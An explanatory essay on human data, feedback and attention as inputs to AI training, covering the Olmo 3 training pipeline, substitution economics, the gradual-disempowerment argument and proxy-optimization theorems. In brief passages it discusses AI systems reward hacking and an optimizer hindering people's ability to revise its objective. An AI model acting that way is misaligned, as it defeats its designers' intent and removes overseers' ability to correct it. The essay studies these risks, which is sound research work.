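# Human Data, Feedback and Attention as Inputs to AI Production

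## What people supply to AI systems, and why it might protect them

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant is a large mathematical model that gets most of its behavior from training. A developer gives the model many examples, or scores its attempts at a task, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The examples and scores come directly or indirectly from people, who wrote the text, judged the answers and spent time using earlier systems. *Human input* means anything people supply that AI production uses. The practical question is whether machines can replace it. The political question is whether a company or government that needs something from people will treat them well for that reason.

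### One model from start to finish

Most commercial developers describe their training material in a few paragraphs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents, dataset by dataset, how the institute and its university partners built a family of language models. These models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, but readers can see from the documentation who supplied what.

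Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76 percent of the mix, academic PDFs about 14 percent and computer code 7 percent. Wikipedia and its sister textbook site make up 0.04 percent. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering for spam, length and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. People wrote most of what remained, generally for reasons unrelated to AI.

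A short second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. By the team's own labels, about 58 percent of these tokens are *synthetic data*, meaning that a model produced them. Over this stage, the smaller Olmo model's average on a group of math tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8, although the stage supplied less than 2 percent of the training text. Some of the synthetic data still derives from human writing. One dataset consists of question-and-answer cards that a model made from Reddit posts, and another consists of questions made from Wikipedia articles.

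At this point the model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Fine-tuning* trains it on examples of requests paired with good responses. The larger version of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, was trained on roughly 2.25 million such examples. About 76,000 of the requests came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. Other models wrote the answers to those requests and most of the remaining answers.

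The next step in the textbook recipe is *preference feedback*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as follows: a model writes several responses to one request, people rank them, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model is then trained to write responses that the second scores highly. The Olmo 3 Think team did this step without having people compare answers. For each of 200,000 requests, it took one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model of the same family, and trained Olmo to prefer the strong model's answer. The team had found that training Olmo to imitate more of the strong model's answers made it worse, but that it could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers.

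The last stage was training with *verifiable rewards*, where an automatic check scores each attempt. For mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer; code has to pass a set of tests. Open-ended chat has no such check, so the team used a language model as the judge. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, developers who train models for reasoning often skip preference tuning and go straight to verifiable rewards. The handbook also cautions that this training reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reward one it never makes. The training therefore depends on what the model learned in earlier stages, which came largely from human writing.

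The team then tested the results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. To choose among candidate versions, the researchers also asked each one a series of questions and judged the character of the answers themselves, which they call a vibe test.

Olmo 3 still depended on people after pretraining, at least indirectly, because its team used answers and judgments from other developers' models, which had human suppliers of their own. Commercial developers still pay for human judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes engaging workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It gives no headcount or budget, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether this work is growing or shrinking. OpenAI's listed sources for GPT-5.6 include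 information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

People also supply data by using a system after its public release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from users who allowed their data to be used or who sent feedback, and states that data from employees' use of internal versions may also be included. It also lists web pages, licensed collections, synthetic data and physical texts that the company acquired. Together, these include a counterpart to every source used for Olmo 3, plus data from live use.

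### Stocks, flows and substitutes

People contribute three kinds of input along this path. *Data* is recorded material, such as articles, code, photographs and conversations. *Feedback and evaluation* are judgments about what a model has done, as when a rater picks the better of two answers or a specialist checks a proof. *Attention* is the time people spend using a system and checking its work, which also produces usage data, the record of what they typed, accepted and rejected. These kinds overlap. For example, the attention someone gave to a WildChat conversation also produced data.

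A second distinction, between stocks and flows, matters more for bargaining power. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3 is a stock. It dates from March 2023, and the institute can train on it again next year whatever happens to Wikipedia's editors. The text is also *nonrival*, meaning that any number of developers can train on it at once. Other inputs are flows, which people have to keep supplying. A rating applies to one answer from one model, and a new model gives new answers with new faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers of production systems rarely run the feedback procedure just once, and that they keep revising the preference data, the test prompts and the safety policies.

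Authors whose work is already in a stock have little left to withhold, whereas people who supply a flow can stop. But Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that datasets age, and that benchmark questions lose their value once they leak into training material. A developer that wants a model to know about recent events also needs people to have written about them. Anthropic's web crawler was still collecting pages in July 2026, the month Claude Opus 5 came out.

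Whether a flow gives anyone leverage depends in turn on what could replace it. Suppose a bakery buys a second oven. Its baker now makes more bread per hour because the dough no longer waits for oven space. The oven and the baker are *complements*, because more of one makes the other more productive. If the bakery buys a machine that shapes loaves, which the baker used to do by hand, the machine and the baker are *substitutes*. Plenty of equipment is both, because it takes over one of the baker's tasks and makes her skill at another more valuable. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, spending shifts toward the input that gets cheaper; if it is below 1, spending shifts toward the one that stays expensive, because buyers cannot easily replace it.

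Oderinwale and Kazlauskas see data and computing power as both complements and substitutes in AI. The two inputs are complements because training the best models takes enormous amounts of both, and substitutes because a firm can use computing power to generate synthetic data in place of human text. The two researchers think synthetic data can replace human text only partially, and least well for unusual cases and new domains, and they say that nobody has measured the elasticities. For Olmo 3, midtraining data was mostly synthetic, while pretraining data still came almost entirely from the web, academic papers and code repositories. One research model cannot establish the elasticities for the whole industry, and they may well differ between, say, mathematics and medical advice.

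### The argument from dependence

More than pay is at stake if the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is right. In their account, markets and governments serve people fairly well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other reason, which they think is easy to overlook and may be more important, is that these institutions cannot run without people.

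The economy depends on people as workers and as customers. Labor has received around 60 percent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A customer can buy a cup of coffee, even if no one in the supply chain cares about her, because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages and because somebody pays for her work too. States also depend on people, for taxes, for soldiers and for officials who carry out orders and can refuse to. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the spread of public schooling and political rights, because a state that wants skilled workers and a willing army has to offer its population something in return.

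If AI did the work instead, firms that kept people involved would lose to firms that did not, and governments would face the same pressure from rival governments. Wages would stop being the main source of household income, and taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on workers. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that institutions would gradually lose their reasons to serve people, even if no AI system rebelled. People might stay comfortable but lose influence or, in the worse outcome, be unable to afford land, energy or food because automated businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies trade among themselves and do not need people as workers or customers.

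The paper argues that redistribution, the obvious remedy, would move the problem rather than solve it. If the state supported everyone out of AI revenue, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

The evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or other resource income instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues claim that such governments can act more independently of the population and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, goes further and asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are prosperous countries whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The evidence therefore supports only part of the argument, since a state that does not need its people's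 taxes may give them little say in government but still keep them housed and fed.

A more general objection is that rich democracies spend a great deal on retired people, who supply little labor, and on people too ill to work at all. Votes, law and fellow feeling evidently provide some protection on their own. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that working populations built those protections when they had leverage, and that no society has yet maintained them without it. They concede that the effect of dependence is hard to recognize because nobody has seen it absent. This explains why people might overlook the danger, but it also means that the size of the effect is a guess.

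*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related complaint that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave the social mechanisms underdeveloped, and that this makes their forecasts rather unlikely. The first claim seems fair, since the paper by Kulveit and colleagues moves quickly from an incentive to its eventual result. The second does not follow, because a gap in a mechanism is a reason to be less sure of the forecast but does not show that the incentive is missing.

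Even if the argument is right, the protection it describes is weaker than it may seem. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies wholly reliant on human labor have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. On their account, dependence left people some influence and ensured that a system which failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. That is a low minimum, well short of *flourishing*, in which people live well by their own standards.

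Data, feedback and attention are inputs to the AI systems that would displace people. If AI took over farming, accounting and soldiering but still went wrong without fresh human judgments, some dependence on people would remain after nearly everything else was automated. How much this protected people would depend partly on how many of them had to supply those judgments. Taxes and mass armies spread leverage widely because they drew on a large part of the population, but an AI system that needed only a few thousand expert graders would not.

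### Who would need the input

Dependence also works differently according to who is dependent. An *optimizer* is anything that strongly pursues an objective, usually a measurable proxy for everything people care about.

A firm pursuing profit can buy a person's judgment without concern for that person's life, and if it paid to keep the public healthy and well educated, its competitors would share the benefit. A state, or a market as a whole, has less room to leave that cost to others, because its own revenue or output falls when the health or education of the people it draws on declines. A market, however, has no one in charge who could respond to such a decline. An AI system with its own objective may give no weight to profit, law or reputation. It would have a use for people only so far as they supplied something that its objective required and that it could not produce itself with fewer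 resources.

For each of these optimizers the protection people might get from supplying AI turns on three questions:

1. Can machines replace the input, and if so, how completely and how soon?
2. What does the input earn, and for whom? Oderinwale and Kazlauskas looked at 24 major data deals and found that only 7 paid the original creators.
3. Does needing the input mean looking after its source? A formal model can state when spending on people's welfare would repay an optimizer. It may turn out that the optimizer does best by keeping people just well enough to go on supplying.

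## A model of when an optimizer spends resources on human welfare

Whether an optimizer looks after people depends on how their welfare affects its objective. Most formal work on this starts from the case in which welfare uses up resources without advancing the objective.

Economists first studied this problem in the design of pay. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores will probably get higher scores, but teachers may spend less time on curiosity or good writing, which the tests leave out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this case to introduce the general result that rewarding one task draws attention away from others that compete for the same time. An employer who cannot measure part of the work may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the part that can be measured. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite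 Evaluation* (2026) applies their theory to AI systems that learn to score well without doing what their designers wanted.

### The model and its main theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of L numbers, called attributes. Each attribute measures something that people value, such as health or leisure, and people are better off whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The designer of an AI system cannot write down all the attributes, so the system pursues a proxy objective that includes only J of them, fewer than L. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the rest.

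The model represents scarcity with a cost function. A state of the world is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit, and increasing any attribute strictly increases the cost. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The system changes the world gradually, through feasible states, and pushes the proxy toward its highest possible value.

Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Neth (2026) spells out the steps of the short proof in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose the final state leaves one omitted attribute, say leisure, above its lower bound.

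1. Reduce leisure slightly. Because cost rises strictly in every attribute, the cost falls and some of the budget becomes free.
2. The proxy does not change, because it does not depend on leisure.
3. Use the free budget to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention, say output. Cost is a continuous function, so a small enough increase stays within the limit.
4. The proxy has now risen. The supposed final state was therefore not the best one available, and the system would not have settled there.

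Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens with every other pair of attributes.

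If each attribute has a lower bound of zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the optimizer ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two attributes at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If the service began with revenue at 2, engagement at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, its total was 17, so the optimizer has made things worse.

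The optimizer did so gradually. With revenue at 2 and diversity at 6, a small cut in diversity frees enough budget to raise revenue by three times the size of the cut. With revenue at 7 and diversity at 1, the same cut raises revenue by only a seventh of its size. The optimizer still makes the trade, because diversity has no weight in its proxy.

Theorem 1 alone does not establish harm. Neth gives a case with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), which people value equally. Neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That leaves people worse off if they started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but slightly better off if they started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

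Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how large the loss can be. It requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility below any given level, provided some attribute the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. Neth objects that the bound may not be that low, and that the theorem excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes the simpler condition that some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than today's. This condition is easy to accept if the attribute is human welfare and its lower bound is starvation.

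Both theorems describe where optimization ends, not how long it takes to get there, and a weak optimizer may never get close. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar result by examining how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe. Under their assumptions, the amount is impractically large if the system is capable enough. They also prove that a system with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the starting point, even with a poor objective. An ordinary company with a crude profit target may be such a system. If so, its record is weak evidence about how a much stronger optimizer would behave.

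### Where the proof fails

The proof depends on its first step, in which cutting an unmentioned attribute always frees resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this by using a cost function that rises in every attribute, so that more of one attribute leaves less of a shared budget for the others. The assumption is reasonable for revenue and diversity on a screen of fixed size. It is much less reasonable for the health of a workforce, since a mine owner who stops feeding the miners saves the price of the food but loses the ore they would have dug.

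If welfare helps produce output, the cost function has to show its net cost, which is what welfare uses minus what it adds to production. When welfare adds more than it uses, cutting it leaves the optimizer with less to spend, so the cut frees no budget for step 3 and the proof fails.

Theorem 1 fails only where the next unit of welfare adds more to the value of output than it costs. Welfare can complement production without meeting this condition. For example, meals that cost 10 and add 3 to the value of output make the miners more productive, but an owner who cares only about profit still gains 7 by withholding them.

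### How much welfare pays for itself

Two worked examples show how much protection this gives people. They are original illustrations with made-up numbers, and neither comes from the papers above.

Suppose an AI developer wants as much training data as possible and can get it from people or machines. If it spends w units of resources on people's welfare, they supply 20√w units of data, because healthier, better educated people write and judge more. The square root gives welfare spending diminishing returns. Each unit of resources the developer spends on machines instead yields s units of equally good synthetic data, no matter how much it already makes.

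The developer should spend on people as long as the next unit of resources yields more data there than it would in machines. At welfare spending w, the next unit yields about 10/√w units of data, the derivative of 20√w. If a unit spent on machines yields s units of data, the developer stops where 10/√w = s, or w = 100/s². The developer therefore spends 100 on welfare if s is 1, 25 if s is 2, and 1 if s is 10.

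The formula does not include the developer's wealth, so the developer spends the same amount on welfare however rich it is, as long as its budget covers that amount. With s = 1, welfare gets a tenth of a budget of 1,000 but only one ten-thousandth of a budget of 1 million, because every further unit goes to machines. People in this example get a minimum level of welfare spending but no share of growth, and that minimum falls to a quarter of its previous level each time machines become twice as productive.

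In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, spending on welfare lowers the net cost of data until that spending reaches 100/s², and raises it after that. Above that level, their proof still holds, and the optimizer cuts welfare spending. Below it, the first step of the proof fails, and the optimizer does better by spending more on welfare.

Synthetic data in this example can replace human data unit for unit, but the developer still spends resources on human welfare because the first units it spends are so productive. With s = 10, shifting its last unit of welfare spending to synthetic data would produce 10 more units of synthetic data but lose 20 units of human data.

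The square root understates the risk because it implies that even a tiny amount of spending on people yields some data. People have fixed needs. Suppose the first 4 units of spending only keep them alive, and data depends on what the developer spends beyond that. With s = 4, the developer does best by spending 10.25 on people, which yields 50 units of data, while machines would produce 41 for the same money. With s = 6, its best option with people is to spend about 6.8 for 33 units, but machines would produce about 41, so it spends nothing on people. As s passes 5, welfare spending drops from 8 to zero in one step. Someone watching this developer would have seen spending decline slowly for years and might have expected it to keep declining at that pace.

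The example also favors spending on human welfare because it assumes that getting the data requires it, whereas a real buyer can often get the data without spending anything on welfare.

### When machines become cheaper

A unit of machine input often cannot replace a unit of human input. Automatic scoring that does the work of ten more graders may be of little use if no one has decided what a good answer is. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace people. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of machines raises the ratio of machines to people by about 2 percent.

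In this model, output depends on human input h and machine input m, weighted equally. Human input costs 1 per unit and machine input costs p. An optimizer gets the most output for its money when spending one more unit of money on either input would add the same output.

At an elasticity of 2, one formula for output is (√h + √m)². An extra unit of human input adds √(m/h) times as much output as an extra unit of machine input. The optimizer chooses h and m so that √(m/h) equals the price of human input divided by the price of machine input, 1/p, which gives h/m = p². Spending on people is then p times spending on machines, so people's share of all spending is p/(1 + p).

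At an elasticity of 0.5, the corresponding formula is hm/(h + m). An extra unit of human input adds (m/h)² times as much as an extra unit of machine input, so h/m = √p and people's share of spending is 1/(1 + √p).

| Price of machine input | Human share of spending, elasticity 2 | Human share of spending, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 91% |

The same hundredfold fall in the price of machines leaves people with almost none of the spending in one case and almost all of it in the other. At an elasticity of exactly 1, their share would stay at 50 percent.

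The two output formulas explain the difference. At an elasticity of 2, an optimizer with no human input still produces m units of output, so it doesn't need people. At 0.5, its output stays below h however much machine input it uses. With 10 units of human input, 10 units of machine input produce 5 units of output, and 1,000 produce only 9.9. Once machines are cheap, the only way to produce much more is to buy more human input.

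Machines make people more productive in both cases. At an elasticity of 2, an extra unit of human input adds 2 units of output when there is one machine unit per human unit, and 11 when there are a hundred machine units per human unit. People and machines are complements in that sense, but people's share of spending still falls to 1 percent because a unit of spending on machines now buys much more. So evidence that AI raises the productivity of the people who work with it does not show whether they will keep their share of income.

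An optimizer can spend a smaller share of its budget on people and still pay them more. Suppose it spends 100 when machines cost 1, and pays people 50. If machines then fall to 0.01 and its budget grows to 10,000, it pays people about 99, or about 1% of its budget, even at an elasticity of 2. It pays them more because a person's next hour is worth more when there are more machines. In the data example, that hour was worth the same however many machines the developer had, so a richer developer spent nothing more on people.

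Two assumptions limit what the table can predict. The first is that the price of human input stays at 1, as if people would supply any quantity at that price. A real shortage would push the price up, and a dominant buyer might hold it down. The second is that the elasticity is fixed. Research can change it, and a developer that pays 91 percent of its costs to people has a strong reason to look for a method that replaces them. A large human share may therefore last only until someone finds such a method.

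How much an optimizer spends on people for the sake of production therefore depends mainly on how well machines can replace them and how much the machines cost. Both can vary with the kind of human input.

### An objective that mentions welfare

In both examples the optimizer gave welfare no weight of its own. A designer or a legislature could try to add welfare to the objective. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study an optimizer whose objective increases with every attribute people value but trades them off at the wrong rates. They also drop the assumption that attributes always compete, and allow any bounded set of feasible states.

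Such an optimizer wastes nothing, so it ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. But Cross and colleagues prove that it could end anywhere on the frontier, because for each point there is some objective, rising in every attribute, that leads only to that point. The worst possible outcome is therefore the frontier point that people would rank lowest.

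Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant. It values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it must divide a budget between cheap ingredients and good ones. Some objectives that count both still lead it to serve as many meals as it can and give up satisfaction completely.

The theorem applies to the data developer, with s = 10 and a budget of 1,000. Its frontier runs from a welfare budget of 1, which yields the most data, to a welfare budget of 1,000, which leaves nothing for machines. Budgets below 1 are not on the frontier, because spending slightly more on welfare would also yield more data. A developer that gives welfare any weight will therefore spend at least 1, but it may spend hardly more. If it values a unit of welfare spending as much as 1 unit of data, it spends 1.23. It spends 4 if it values that unit at 5, 100 at 9, and the whole budget at 10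 or above. A designer who mistakenly set the weight at 5 instead of 9 would cut the welfare budget by 96 percent.

Because welfare is useful for production, the frontier excludes the worst states for people. The weight the optimizer places on welfare then determines which of the remaining points it chooses. If welfare and output always rose and fell together, the frontier would be a single point and the weights would not matter. Cross and colleagues note that some feasible sets rule out even partial catastrophe, while others allow complete catastrophe, in which the optimizer's favorite state is the worst one for people. They consider both kinds of set unnatural.

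Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could catch a bad objective before release. In one version of their model, developers check that the system's values match human values to within some tolerance across nearly all states of the world. Some objective will pass this check, however strict it is, and still rank the worst state highest, because its error can sit in a tiny region that the check almost never samples. They admit that the objective they construct for this proof is not natural.

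These results all show that bad objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which objectives training favors. They point out that even if we assume it favors simple ones, the estimate can be as high or as low as we like, depending on how we measure simplicity. Their theorem is still a good reason not to rely on an objective just because it mentions welfare.

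*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, suggests that each attribute could also stand for one person's welfare. An objective might then count everybody and still leave a few people with nearly everything. On this reading, a developer that needs only a few thousand expert graders has a reason to spend on those graders. Everyone else's welfare only uses up resources, and Theorem 1 applies to them as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote it.

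### Limits that people set from outside

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer remedies that do not require the optimizer to need people. One is to forbid the optimizer from changing any attribute that its proxy omits. The designer can then choose a proxy that improves only when there is a real gain. A legal minimum for wages or safety similarly constrains a firm, but only on the attributes the law names.

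Another remedy is to keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most to people. In the model, this works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Designers can also combine both remedies. Each new proxy then trades the attribute that matters least at the margin against the one that matters most, while the other attributes are kept fixed, and the process converges on the best feasible state.

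Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. Designers use proxies because some attributes are hard to measure, but this remedy requires them to measure every attribute and its importance. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping optimization when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. Even that requires people to notice the decline in time and know what caused it.

Revising a proxy takes human judgment, so this use of human input might outlast many others. But the revision benefits the people whose welfare is at stake, and they are the ones who want it. It does not help an optimizer that pursues a fixed proxy, because a new proxy would direct it away from the state that scores highest on the old one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition that their model cannot provide, which is that the system must not hinder people's ability to change its objective.

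## Human writing and recorded work as training data

Recorded human writing suits pretraining because predicting the next token well takes many abilities. A model that correctly continues a proof, a recipe or a quarrel has picked up some mathematics, cooking or psychology along the way. No one has to supply the answers, since the rest of the document contains them. Researchers have measured fairly directly how well machines can replace this writing.

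### What more text buys

Researchers track progress by the *loss*, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, measured on text outside its training set. Lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in that fit and re-estimated the formula from the published charts:

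L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.8172 is a floor that no model can get below, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*). The middle term is the loss added when the model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and the last term is the loss added when there is too little training text.

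Doubling the text from 100 billion tokens lowers the formula's last term from 0.197 to 0.153, a drop of 0.044. Doubling it from 10 trillion tokens lowers the term from 0.0366 to 0.0284, a drop of 0.008. The second doubling takes 100 times as much new text and lowers the term by less than a fifth as much, so the average new token has about 1/540 of the effect. The training runs behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens, so the figures for 10 trillion are extrapolations.

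Developers kept wanting more text despite these diminishing returns because they were also building larger models. No model, however large, could get below a loss of 1.854 with 10 trillion tokens. For a given amount of computing, the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed. A developer who doubles the size of a model therefore wants twice as much text.

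The formula unrealistically treats every token as equally useful. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) trained image classifiers on different subsets of a standard photograph collection, all with the same balance of categories. Small, well-chosen subsets produced better classifiers than large, badly chosen ones at every computing budget.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) based their estimate on the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index and an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. In the 2024 revision, this method gave 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on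 and that repeating it in training could increase the effective supply up to fivefold. Epoch AI's summary of the revision, published under the same title, gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens after both adjustments.

Training sets had been growing by about 2.4 times a year. On that basis, Epoch AI gave an 80 percent chance that developers would fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Many developers use more text than the recommended 20-to-1 ratio because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. Exceeding the ratio fivefold would move the date to 2027, and exceeding it a hundredfold would move it to 2025.

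The first version of the paper had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The date changed because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models tolerate some repetition in their training data. A similar discovery could change it again.

As of late 2026, publicly described training sets are far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists 36 trillion for the Chinese Qwen3 models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion. If training sets had grown 2.4 times a year from the 10 trillion typical of 2024, they would now contain about 58 trillion. The leading American developers do not publish their totals, so one of them may have used a larger one.

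But most developers cannot get 300 trillion tokens, since that figure covers everything Google indexes and counts repetitions. Many open training sets come from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that holds about 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40 percent of it is usable, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion tokens, and the largest published training sets are already in that range. Site owners are also withdrawing material, and *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company Pleias, mentions countermeasures some have taken against AI crawlers. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that data, rather than computing power, is now the bottleneck, which seems about right for developers who rely on public archives.

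Two obvious ways of getting more human text look unpromising. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a thousand trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they regard training on private messages as a grave violation of privacy. Hiring people to write is too expensive. They calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A general shortage of text is therefore unlikely to create many jobs for writers, though developers may still pay for particular kinds of writing.

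### Repeating and filtering what exists

Reusing existing text is the cheapest substitute for new text. In pretraining, a few passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, according to earlier research that *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews. The benefit of further passes falls quickly.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to a billion parameters, with up to 16 passes over the same text. Each extra pass did more damage than the one before because the models overfitted, memorizing the training text at the expense of predicting new text. In the simplest version of their formula, the penalty for repetition is proportional to R × N/U, where R is the number of extra passes, N is the size of the model and U is the amount of unique text. Doubling the model's size while keeping the text and the number of passes the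 same therefore doubles the penalty, so repetition is a poorer substitute for new text when a developer enlarges its model without adding unique text.

The penalty changes which model size and number of passes a developer should choose. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, the best choice under the Chinchilla law was ten passes with a model of 700 million parameters. Under the new formula, it was three passes with a model of 2.2 billion parameters, which needed about the same amount of computing and predicted text clearly better. Strong weight decay, a technique that keeps a model's internal numbers small, can also reduce the damage. It cut overfitting by about 70 percent.

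Filtering improves a collection but shrinks it, and it cannot add facts that nobody wrote down. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues discuss, researchers got the best results from a tenth of the raw Common Crawl text, and repeating that tenth worked as well as adding the rest. Villalobos and colleagues expect little further improvement from careful data selection, since the gains so far have been modest.

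### Rewriting

Developers now produce trillions of tokens by using a language model to rewrite human documents, for instance turning a web page into questions and answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them from rephrased web pages. The need for synthetic text is greater in languages with less text online. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a model built mainly for Korean, describes a training set of about 19.7 trillion tokens in which the synthetic share reached 64 percent in the later phases.

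In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked how large the share of rewrites should be. They added this share to the Chinchilla law and included the compute used to generate the rewrites in the budget.

In their first set of experiments, human text was plentiful. They used educational web pages, along with similar pages that a small model had rewritten as math lessons, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. The rewrites came from a 486-billion-token collection that *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduced. They trained models on eleven mixes, fitted the formula to the small runs, and tested its forecast on 22-billion-parameter models trained with 33 times as much computing as any run in the fit.

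For general web text, the formula predicted that 32 percent rewrites would be best. The researchers trained four of the large models, on 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent rewrites, and the one with 32 percent did best. Its loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for human text alone. This measure does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The best share was under 10 percent at the smallest computing budget and rose with the budget. According to the formula, it levels off at 32 percent, so a larger share of synthetic text would make a model worse even with unlimited computing.

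According to the formula, the best training data for mathematics and code was rewrites alone. The large model's math score, where lower is better, improved from 1.33 with no rewrites to 0.80 with only rewrites. This is weaker evidence against the need for human writing than it looks, because the model that wrote the rewrites had itself trained on specialized collections of mathematics and code, which contained better material than the educational pages. The new model seems to have learned from those collections indirectly, through the rewrites.

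The second set of experiments removed most of this outside help. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on that text, then gave it 1,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best run on human text alone. For the largest model, the best share they tested rose from 13 percent, at a budget equal to three passes over the human text, to 71 percent at 24 passes. Since the rewriter had been trained on little beyond the same 5 billion tokens, most of the gain probably came from training on the same content in different forms. On question answering, however, human text alone remained better up to a budget of six passes.

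These models are much smaller than the best commercial ones, and rewriting helped less when the researchers started from a different collection of web text. But the result for web text agrees with an earlier study of more than a thousand models, which Roberts and colleagues cite. That study found that models did best when about 30 percent of their training text was rephrased, and that models trained only on rephrased text did worse than those trained on human text.

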